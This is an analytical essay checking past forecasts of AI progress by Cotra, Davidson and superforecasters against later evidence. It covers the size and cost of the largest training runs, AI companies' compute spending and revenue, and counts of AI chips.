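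Chips were also scarce. The H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, is about three times as fast, so 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed about 800,000 H100s running for months. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year. Even a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments.

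Those experiments don't appear in the record because Epoch AI counts only the final training run. It thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total than developing GPT-4.5. Cotra and Davidson also forecast the largest single run, so the record is the right comparison for their numbers. But in 2025 it was a poor guide to how much computing power a developer was using.

OpenAI went back to larger runs with GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company called it its largest run ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. OpenAI gave no figure in FLOP, but the number of chips allows a rough estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that they were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and each of these can perform about 2.5 × 10^15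 operations a second. At 40 percent of full speed, 100,000 of them would complete 9 × 10^26 operations in 100 days or 1.6 × 10^27 in six months, and lower-precision arithmetic could double that. A run of several months is plausible because OpenAI's chief executive said in March 2026 that a model was already training at the site, and *GPT 6*, a log of statements about the model, links his remark to Astra. The total could be from 7 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and 10^27 is a reasonable central guess.

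That would be only twice Grok 4's total, 14 months later. Growth of 5x a year would have taken the record to about 3 × 10^27, the top of the range for Astra. OpenAI's largest run has grown about 3x a year since GPT-4 if the central guess for Astra is right, and about 4x a year if the highest is.

Growth may have slowed, or another developer may have carried out a bigger run without publishing the details. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data center belonging to xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, it could complete 3 × 10^27 operations in about two months. Epoch AI's overview of its findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but the overview is probably out of date, because it also lists a data center half the size of Colossus 2 as the world's largest. The overview's growth rate of 5x a year doesn't show whether growth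 has slowed recently, because one slow year would barely change a trend fitted to six years of data.

### Cotra's level for 2025

In 2020, Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that each dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations, which implies a total of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26. The forecast was close partly because two errors offset each other. Cotra overestimated spending and underestimated how much computation each dollar would buy. According to Epoch AI, the most advanced models of 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

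In 2022 she corrected the hardware price but kept the same spending figure. At the new price of 3.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, or 7.6 times what was used to train Grok 4. The correction therefore made the estimate of the largest run less accurate. Her $1 billion was conditional, so the shortfall doesn't refute her, but anyone who used the corrected inputs to describe 2025 overestimated developers' computation by almost one order of magnitude.

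Developers may be near that level now. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's chief executive has said 400,000 GPUs will come online for OpenAI's next models. A training run as long as Astra's that used all of these GPUs would take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

For the years before 2025, Cotra expected roughly the right growth in the largest training run, or too much. To get from GPT-3 to her original level for 2025, the largest run had to grow about 4.2x a year, and to get to the corrected level it had to grow about 6.5x. From 2025 on, her inputs for spending and hardware together imply growth of only 1.9x a year. Astral Codex Ten and others say she underestimated growth because they compare this slower rate with the growth measured since 2020, most of which took place before 2025.

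The criticism is a fair warning about the path after 2025. If runs keep growing 5x a year from Grok 4's level, they will overtake even her corrected path in 2027, and the ratio between the two will grow 2.7-fold every year after that. But the little evidence from 2026 fits her original inputs better than the corrected ones. The original inputs give 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP for that year, close to the central guess for Astra, while the corrected ones give 7 × 10^27.

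The FTM more clearly underestimates growth. Even after wake-up, around 2034, Davidson's components other than better algorithms add up to only 0.51 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2x. Developers had already been increasing the compute in their largest runs faster than that since 2020, while AI was automating very little work.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Comparing GPT-4 with Grok 3 helps show where the growth came from, because something is known about the hardware behind both. The Grok 3 entry in *Compute-intensive models*, a public database, is based on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. That is four times as many chips as OpenAI used for GPT-4, each a little over three times as fast, which accounts for a factor of about 13 out of the total 22-fold increase in compute. The remaining factor of 1.7 must come from a longer run or busier chips. If xAI's chips,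 like OpenAI's, ran at a third of full speed, Grok 3's run lasted a little over five months, compared with three for GPT-4. The number of chips contributed 0.6 OOMs to the increase, their speed 0.5 and the remaining factor 0.2. The two releases were almost two years apart, so this growth also comes to 5x a year.

Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4x a year (90 percent interval 1.3x to 1.5x) across 38 of the largest language models released since 2020. It attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer training runs. The share since 2020 looks smaller, because 1.4x a year is only about a fifth of the 5x annual growth in training compute when both are measured in orders of magnitude.

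Cotra and Davidson did not need a separate term for run length, because they counted spending as what a developer pays for the operations in a single run, as if it rented the chips by the hour. A longer run costs more on this measure, so growth in run length is already included in the spending figure. The omission would matter if spending meant the price of buying a cluster, since a developer could then run the cluster for twice as long and get twice the computation for the same price. Epoch AI estimates that training costs, measured per run, rise 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5x, which together explain the full 5x annual growth in computation. The forecasters' error was to expect too little growth in spending, part of which paid for longer runs.

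Runs can't keep getting longer forever, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and better methods. Suppose the release date is fixed. Starting a month earlier adds a month of computation, but the whole run then uses chips and algorithms that are a month older. If the two together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* yields effective compute in proportion to

L × e^(−gL)

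which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's update of this argument uses algorithmic progress of 3x a year and hardware progress of 1.35x. The natural logarithms of these rates add up to 1.4, so the best length is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, the largest runs reach that length in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. At 6x a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length for a training run is only 5.7 months, barely longer than the estimate for Grok 3. Growing budgets would shorten it further, since a developer who waits could also afford more chips, but the analysis leaves them out because engineers can add new chips during a run.

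When training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x unless another factor grows faster. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites.

### Two earlier claims about the trend

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, reported in *AI and Compute* that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year. They saw reasons to think the trend could continue but did not say for how long.

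The trend had just ended. The last model in their series was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go in 2017. AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and Epoch AI finds nothing else on that scale until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. A trend line ending at such an outlier was bound to be too steep. Extended from 10^23 FLOP in late 2017, it would have reached almost 200 times GPT-3's compute by mid-2020 and about 10^31 FLOP by mid-2025. The latter figure is 20,000 times Grok 4's compute and as much as Cotra's short-horizon anchor requires.

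Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, argued in 2022 that this growth could not last because training would become too expensive, there would not be enough chips, and engineers would struggle to make so many of them work on one model. They were right that doubling every 3.4 months was unsustainable. But compute was already doubling only about two-thirds as often, and the limits they described did not slow growth further for at least three years. Grok 3, released three years after their paper, used about 1,500 times the training compute of GPT-3. A chip shortage eventually forced OpenAI to choose between training a much larger GPT-5 and serving its users, but by then its largest run had already grown about 200-fold.

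## Spending on training runs and data centers

Developers made their largest training runs bigger mainly by spending more on them. "AI spending" can mean several things, however. The cost of a final training run covers only the computation that produced one model. A company's yearly compute bill also covers experiments, unreleased models and answering users' questions. Capital spending is what the owners of data centers, mostly large technology companies, pay up front for buildings and chips they will use for years. For 2025, the figures range from about $500 million for the most expensive known run to more than $400 billion for capital spending.

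These sums overlap because OpenAI rents chips from cloud companies, and part of what it pays them covers data centers already counted in their capital spending. Cotra and the tournament participants forecast the cost of a single training run, which most of the sums in the news don't measure.

### The price of a single run

One way to estimate the cost of a training run is to multiply the hours its chips were in use by the market rate for renting them. Another is to amortize the hardware by spreading its purchase price over its useful life, charge the run for the time it took, and add the cost of electricity. If a developer pays $3 billion for chips that last four years and trains a model on them for four months, the run's share of the hardware cost is $250 million.

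Both methods leave out the researchers' pay. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated costs for up to 45 models, with and without staff. They found that chips and staff were the two largest costs for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each, while energy made up only 2 to 6 percent of the total.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 using both rental prices and the cost of owning the chips. It estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, which would cost $490 million to rent at about $2 an hour. Amortized hardware plus 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity also came to $490 million. The match suggests that rental prices were close to the cost of ownership. Both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that estimate, and xAI's public statements about the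 run were vague.

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, each rented at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million, the low ends give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion.

The only way to estimate GPT-6 Astra's training cost is to scale up from Grok 4's. At Grok 4's price per operation, 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion. Since then, the computation a dollar buys has grown by roughly 1.5x a year as chips have improved, which lowers the estimate to about $600 million. Because the amount of computation used to train Astra is very uncertain, anything from $400 million to $2 billion is plausible.

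| Forecast or run | Date | Cost | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast (2020) | 2025 | $1 billion | Computation, priced as if rented |
| Superforecasters' median (2022) | End of 2024 | $35 million | Spending on computation |
| GPT-4.5 | Trained in 2024 | About $400 million | Rental price |
| Grok 4 | Released July 2025 | $490 million | Rental price; amortized hardware and power give the same |
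| GPT-6 Astra | Released September 2026 | Perhaps $600 million to $1 billion | Scaled from Grok 4 |

### Cotra and the superforecasters

Cotra's $1 billion forecast was too high by a factor of about 2.5, based on Grok 4's cost in 2020 dollars. The outcome fell between that forecast and her conservative figure of $300 million. She had reasoned that $1 billion was consistent with the growth OpenAI reported in 2018 and that companies such as Google could easily afford it. In 2022, after technology shares had fallen sharply, she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 "a little less likely". Her expectations for the first years were also high. Hadshar reports that she thought it quite likely that somebody would complete an $80 million run by the end of 2021. In mid-2023, Epoch AI still put the most expensive known run below $100 million. However, Cotra expected developers to keep their most expensive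 runs secret, so the public record could understate the true maximum.

The superforecasters made a much larger error, although they answered two years later and about a nearer date. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than five months after the forecasting closed, had already cost more than that, and GPT-4.5 cost about ten times as much. Their long-run forecast was even further off. Hadshar calculates that their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that the cost doubles every 8.4 years, which puts the most expensive run of 2050 at about $300 million, a figure that Grok 4 passed in 2025.

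The teams' written reasons help explain the miss. Those with low forecasts typically multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Some wrote that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting costs, or that a shortage of text would keep language models small. But Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Participants with higher forecasts started from company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects and assumed that spending would climb quickly towards those levels. Cotra had used much the same method, and starting from what companies could afford proved more accurate than starting from the cost of the last published model.

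### Growth after 2025

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, which is about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year, so her rate looks far too low.

She based this rate on a guess about 2040 rather than on past spending. She guessed that by then a company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to build a transformative model, and that the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computation for its final run. That left about $100 billion for the run. To reach that from $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to double roughly every two years. The rate therefore depends on how soon a company would be willing to spend that much. If costs kept growing 3.5x a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run would reach $100 billion in late 2029, about a decade earlier than she assumed.

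So far the most expensive runs have not kept up with that pace. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, in 2023 dollars. The record was still in the hundreds of millions, about ten times the cost of GPT-4, so it had grown only about 2x a year since March 2023. Cotra's path gives $1.4 billion for 2026, and Astra probably cost less, so her forecast of the level still looks too high six years after she made it, even though spending grew faster for most of that time than she expected it to after 2025. A single run of $1.7 billion in 2026 would put costs back on the 3.5x trend, and a developer could have done one without disclosing it.

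### What AI companies spend on computing

The companies' total compute bills have grown faster than the cost of their final runs. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. He finds that OpenAI's spending grows about 3x a year. OpenAI started from a higher level and has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget.

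| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | $433 million |
| 2024 | About $7 billion | |
| 2025 | About $17 billion | $2.3 billion in the first half |
| 2026 | About $50 billion committed | $8.9 billion in the first half, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter |

Anthropic's half-year figures come from its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). They are more reliable than the OpenAI figure for 2024, which Epoch AI assembled from press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors before the year ended.

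Anthropic's spending in the third quarter overstates how much extra computation it got. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion, about half of the quarter's bill, on chips rented at short notice. Anthropic told investors that these cost significantly more than comparable chips under its multi-year contracts. It plans to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

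### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The final training runs of the models it released from about April 2024 to March 2025 cost about $500 million in total, equal to about 10 percent of the research and development figure and 7 percent of the two combined.

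The rest of the research money went to work that outsiders rarely see. Developers test ideas in many smaller runs before committing to a large one, and most of the ideas fail or need changes. Developers also generate training data with models, do basic research and train models that they decide not to release. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu (2026) looked at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

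These percentages are rough because OpenAI doesn't say how it separates training from research, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years the company had spread some of its research costs over. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of computing operations is probably larger than its share of spending. These uncertainties are unlikely to raise the final run's share from a tenth to more than half.

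Cotra assumed that a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run. Research computing, excluding salaries, cost about 4 times as much as final runs at MiniMax, 8 times at Z.ai and 10 times at OpenAI. The comparison is loose because a year's research covers more than one project, but a figure near the top of her range looks more realistic than one near the bottom. A higher ratio leaves less of a given project budget for the final run.

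By 2026 the share had probably fallen further. If Astra cost $1 billion, it took 2 percent of OpenAI's compute budget for the year. Someone who projected the size of the largest run from the growth of that budget would have expected a much bigger model.

### Capital spending

Cloud companies and other large technology firms pay for most of the data centers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest of them reached $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, four times its level when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

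- **2023:** about $155 billion, if spending continued at the rate implied for the time of GPT-4's release.
- **2025:** about $410 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.
- **2026:** $770 billion on Epoch AI's projection, with more than $1 trillion to follow in 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gave a figure of nearly $700 billion in April.

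The totals differ partly because some include Oracle. The totals also include spending on things other than AI chips, such as warehouses. By these figures, spending grew about fivefold in three years, or 1.7x a year.

Davidson's 2023 figures were much smaller. He cited estimates of $10 billion to $100 billion for the AI market. In his model, the world's spending on computation doubles only about every three years, even after "wake-up", when investors grasp what AI could earn. The large technology companies' capital spending doubled twice in the three years after GPT-4. The AI portion probably grew even faster, since these companies were already spending heavily on ordinary cloud services in 2023.

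The owner of a one-gigawatt data center has to spend about $38 billion before renting out any chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic pays roughly that much for a year of computing at its third-quarter rate. The large technology companies have begun to run short of cash for building data centers. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter.

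### Did investors wake up too early?

In the FTM, wake-up occurs when AI can readily automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. Nobody has measured that percentage, but Davidson gave a way to estimate it from the value AI adds to the economy. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he reasoned that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to the world economy to have automated 1 percent of cognitive tasks, so 6 percent would be worth about $3 trillion a year. The market estimates he cited in 2023 correspond to at most 0.2 percent.

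Capital spending quadrupled over the next three years, so the surge started when AI was far short of the threshold. In the FTM, wake-up raises the growth of spending on the largest training run to about 2.5x a year, but training costs had already been growing at about that rate since 2016.

Market size is arguably a poor measure of whether AI has met Davidson's threshold, which also counts tasks that companies could automate but have not yet started on. By that definition, AI may well have passed 6 percent by late 2026, even though Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is tiny beside $3 trillion a year. In November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. But defenders of the threshold would still have to argue that AI could readily automate 6 percent of all cognitive work in early 2023, and Davidson, writing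 that year, thought the figure was below 1 percent.

The idea behind wake-up was more accurate than the threshold chosen for it. Investors did see what AI might earn, and they put in money as a result. Setting the threshold at a few tenths of a percent would move wake-up to about 2023 and bring the model much closer to what happened, so part of the model's error comes from this input.

Part of it is structural, because the rule makes investment depend on what AI can already do, while companies are spending on what they expect it to do. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, to be paid over the next two decades. Automation in 2026 can't explain contracts that long. Companies sign them because they expect far more demand later and because a competitor might otherwise take the capacity. Expectations can also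 fall while the technology keeps improving, which a model with a one-way switch can't represent.

The FTM was also wrong about where the new money would go. After wake-up, the fastest-growing component in the model is the largest run's share of the world's AI computation. Companies instead put most of the new money into serving users and running experiments, and the growth in the cost of the largest run slowed after GPT-4. This affects the speed of the transition as well as its date, because Davidson's shortest transitions, of less than a year, depend mostly on a developer being able to move a large part of the existing chips into one run after AI reaches 20 percent automation. With an early wake-up, developers could have made this shift before then, but they mostly haven't. If Astra cost $1 billion, a run ten times as expensive would take only a fifth of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

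## Revenue of AI companies

Neither Cotra nor Davidson forecast AI revenue, but both used it as evidence. Cotra's 2022 update took account of how slowly useful products were arriving. Davidson inferred from estimates of a $10 billion to $100 billion AI market that AI could automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, though he said in his summary for Open Philanthropy that he didn't know how reliable those estimates were. OpenAI and market analysts did forecast revenue.

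### Forecasts from 2022 and 2023

In December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. Both figures were far too low. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later put its 2023 revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year, or almost $200 million a month. According to Wildeford's *AI is probably not a bubble*, the company lost $5 billion in 2024 on $9 billion of spending, which implies revenue of about $4 billion, four times the projection. OpenAI underestimated the starting level but overestimated growth, since it expected revenue to grow fivefold between the two years and the yearly rate only tripled.

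Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, seems by contrast to have forecast too much revenue. In June 2023 it forecast that the market for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion in 2032, reaching $137 billion in 2024, $217 billion in 2025 and $304 billion in 2026. Exponential View's *The State of the AI Economy* estimates the industry's revenue at $110 billion in 2025, or 51 percent of Bloomberg's forecast, and projects $175 billion for 2026, or 58 percent.

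But nearly all of the $40 billion that Bloomberg Intelligence counted for 2022 was hardware and infrastructure, and it expected these to still make up about half of the market in 2032. The $770 billion of capital spending projected for 2026 is 2.5 times the whole market that Bloomberg Intelligence forecast for that year, though not all of it is for AI. The forecast therefore overestimated what users would spend on AI and greatly underestimated what companies would spend on the hardware to build it.

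Exponential View's totals are rough. It also reports that revenue has been growing by about 35 percent a quarter, which would more than triple revenue in a year, but its two annual totals differ by a factor of only 1.6.

### OpenAI and Anthropic year by year

The two companies' own figures are more precise, but they come in two kinds. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is what a company would earn in a year at its latest pace, often calculated as one month's revenue times 12. Recognized revenue is what the company earned over a period under accounting rules.

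Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's run rate from January 2024 to May 2026. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* gives later figures and most of the figures for OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed its recognized revenue when it filed to go public in October 2026, and Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) lists the amounts.

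| Year | OpenAI, annualized | Anthropic, annualized | Anthropic, recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | $87 million (January 2024) | $41 million |
| 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion (December) | $386 million |
| 2025 | $20 billion (year end) | $9 billion (year end) | $4.6 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion (September and November) | Over $65 billion (July) | $33.2 billion (January to September) |

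For a company growing this fast, the two measures are far apart. If the run rate is *R* at the end of the year and has grown steadily by a factor of *g* since the beginning, recognized revenue for the year is

R × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

Anthropic's run rate grew from $87 million to $1 billion in 2024, so *g* is 11.5 and the formula gives $374 million, close to the $386 million it recognized. Comparing a forecast of 2024 revenue with the December run rate would have overstated the outcome 2.6-fold. For 2025, the formula's $3.6 billion is too low because growth wasn't steady. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, the run rate had reached $4 billion by July, when steady growth would have taken it to about $3 billion.

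The two companies' combined run rate grew 3.4x in 2024 and 4.1x in 2025. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts it at $100 billion by July 2026. The superforecasters whose fairly recent predictions he reviewed had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026.

Recognized revenue supports Todd's count. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.95 billion for Anthropic, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports $10 billion for OpenAI. Together, that is about $27 billion in three months, or $108 billion a year. If OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in September, it must have averaged about $35 billion in July and August for the quarter to total $10 billion. Adding Anthropic's annualized $65 billion for July gives a combined rate of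 about $100 billion that month.

Growth has slowed since then. Nolan reports that Anthropic's recognized revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, and most of the third-quarter increase probably came early. If Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of $65 billion throughout July, the rate averaged only about $69 billion in August and September. People familiar with the company had told Reuters to expect $100 billion by the end of the year. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's run rate did not change between the end of September and the end of November, and was 20 percent below the company's plan. Two flat months do not establish a new trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the fourfold yearly growth will continue into 2027.

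Annualizing also assumes that customers will keep buying. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, many without a long-term commitment. These customers can cut their spending at once. Some customers may also have to leave. Anthropic estimates, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue from January to September came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms.

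### Sales through cloud companies

In September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the reported figure was $50 billion. The gap came from accounting rather than a change in sales. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell some of their models through cloud providers such as Amazon, but they book these sales differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's model, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and treat the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's method, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

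Whether revenue is counted before the cloud partners' cut (gross) or after it (net) matters much more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of what it earns through them, and that these sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. Deducting the partners' cut would therefore lower Anthropic's total by about 8 percent. Counting gross revenue, as Anthropic does, raises OpenAI's total by 40 percent, which suggests that OpenAI's partners keep a large part of what their customers pay for its models. Todd's $100 billion matches the reported figures only if Anthropic's is gross and OpenAI's is net. In September, the two companies' combined annualized revenue was nearly $140 billion gross, or a little over $110 billion net.

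Gross revenue is the better measure of what customers spend on AI, as long as it isn't added to cloud companies' revenue. Suppose a business buys $100 of Anthropic's output through Amazon. Anthropic books $100 and Amazon books a fee of about $16. Anthropic spent 48 percent of its revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, if Amazon supplies the computing, it books another $48, part of which pays for chips that a chip maker has already booked as sales. Adding up the sales of AI, cloud and chip companies would therefore count the customer's $100 as well over $164.

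The overlap is large because the same few companies have several roles. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, supply much of its computing and resell its models. Anthropic is due to pay them and Microsoft at least $269 billion in total for computing.

### From revenue to automated tasks

Davidson's rule of thumb is $0.5 trillion a year for each percent of cognitive tasks. He based it on world output of about $100 trillion a year, about half of which goes to workers. He noted that the figure is somewhat too high because many tasks are partly physical. By this rule, the 20 percent at which his transition begins corresponds to $10 trillion a year.

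Exponential View's figure of $175 billion for 2026 is a little under 0.2 percent of world output. If dividing revenue by $50 trillion gives the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated, that share is 0.35 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic alone, at their third-quarter rate of $108 billion a year, account for 0.2 percent. The top of Davidson's range implied the same share for all AI in 2023, when the two companies together earned about $2 billion a year.

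The weak point is the step from revenue to value. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, while revenue depends on what AI companies charge. If AI does an hour of work that used to cost $50, and the customer pays $2 for it, the task counts as $50 in Davidson's measure but adds only $2 to revenue. The inferred share is therefore

share of tasks = revenue × m / $50 trillion

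where *m* is the value, at 2020 wages, of the human work that each dollar of AI revenue replaces. Using revenue directly, as in the calculation above, assumes that *m* is 1.

| Share of cognitive tasks automated | Worth a year at 2020 wages | m needed with $175 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | $175 billion | 1 |
| 1% | $0.5 trillion | 3 |
| 6% (wake-up in the FTM) | $3 trillion | 17 |
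| 20% (start of Davidson's transition) | $10 trillion | 57 |

Nobody has measured *m* across the economy. For work that AI fully takes over, it should be above 1, since a company has little reason to replace an employee with something that costs as much. A value of 3 seems quite plausible, and would mean that AI has already passed 1 percent. But some revenue replaces no labor, because customers also pay for failed attempts and for work they would never have hired anyone to do.

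Competition tends to raise *m* over time. Anthropic told investors that lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, even as customers used its models more. Exponential View finds that a 10 percent fall in the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for, raises use by 12 to 18 percent. Revenue then rises by only 1 to 6 percent. Revenue growth therefore understates growth in use, and a forecaster who measures automation by revenue growth will tend to notice progress late.

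Revenue also excludes the use of free versions and companies' internal use of their own models. Davidson's percentage includes tasks that nobody has started to automate, so even a perfect measure of *m* would give only a lower limit on it.

### Investors' money

Revenue could overstate demand for AI if companies sell below cost, because customers may buy services that they wouldn't pay for at full price. AI companies have raised enormous sums that they could use to cover the losses. OpenAI spent about $2.25 for every dollar of revenue in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion on $10 billion of revenue, so it was still spending about $2.35 per dollar of revenue.

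These losses include the cost of developing new models, so they don't show that OpenAI sells below cost. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running its models for users, less than half of its revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, after research costs. In the third quarter, it had expenses of $17.5 billion and revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic's customers are paying nearly all of its costs, so subsidized prices can explain little of its growth.

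AI companies' revenue can also come indirectly from investors. Many startups build products on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and pay for them with venture capital. If their investors stopped funding them, this revenue would disappear even if the models kept improving. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue from January to September 2026, so a few such companies could noticeably affect the total. Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic are less of a problem for this measure, because Anthropic spends the money on their computing, which inflates their sales but doesn't add to Anthropic's.

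Even if investors were ultimately paying for half of the $175 billion, the share of tasks inferred from it would fall only from 0.35 to 0.18 percent. The uncertainty about *m* affects this estimate much more.

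## The world's stock of AI chips and what a dollar buys

Chip sales provide a check on two inputs to the FTM, the world's spending on computation and how much computation a dollar buys. However, chip makers rarely say how many chips they have sold.

### How outsiders count the chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate chip sales from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from data center computing hardware separately from its revenue from gaming chips and networking equipment. Epoch AI splits each quarter's computing revenue among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each share by an estimated average price. In the first quarter of 2024, for example, H100s and the similar H200s brought in about $15 billion. At roughly $28,000 each, that is about 550,000 chips.

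Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chip models by converting them to H100-equivalents, based on how many operations on 8-bit numbers each chip can perform per second. An A100 counts as 0.3 of an H100, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as 2.5.

Epoch AI counts Google's chips differently because Google designs its own, called TPUs, and until recently did not sell them to anyone. Google buys them from Broadcom, which organises their production. Epoch AI uses Broadcom's statements and press reports to estimate how much Google spends on TPUs, then divides by an estimated price per chip, which is the production cost plus Broadcom's margin. Leaving out TPUs would substantially understate the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and almost 4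 million of those are TPUs.

Estimated prices are the weakest part of the calculation, but Nvidia has provided one check. Its chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The revenue method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Errors of that size don't matter much for a quantity that doubles in less than a year. The estimates for Amazon's chips are less certain, and the count leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq.

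Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired. If sales grow by a factor of *g* each year and every chip lasts *L* years, the retired chips make up a share

g^(−L)

of all the computing power ever sold. With growth of 2.5x a year and a life of four years, that is less than 3 percent. If sales grew only 1.6x a year, it would be 15 percent, so a count that ignores retirements will become less accurate if growth slows.

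### Yearly sales and the installed stock

The computing power sold each year is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The total for the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

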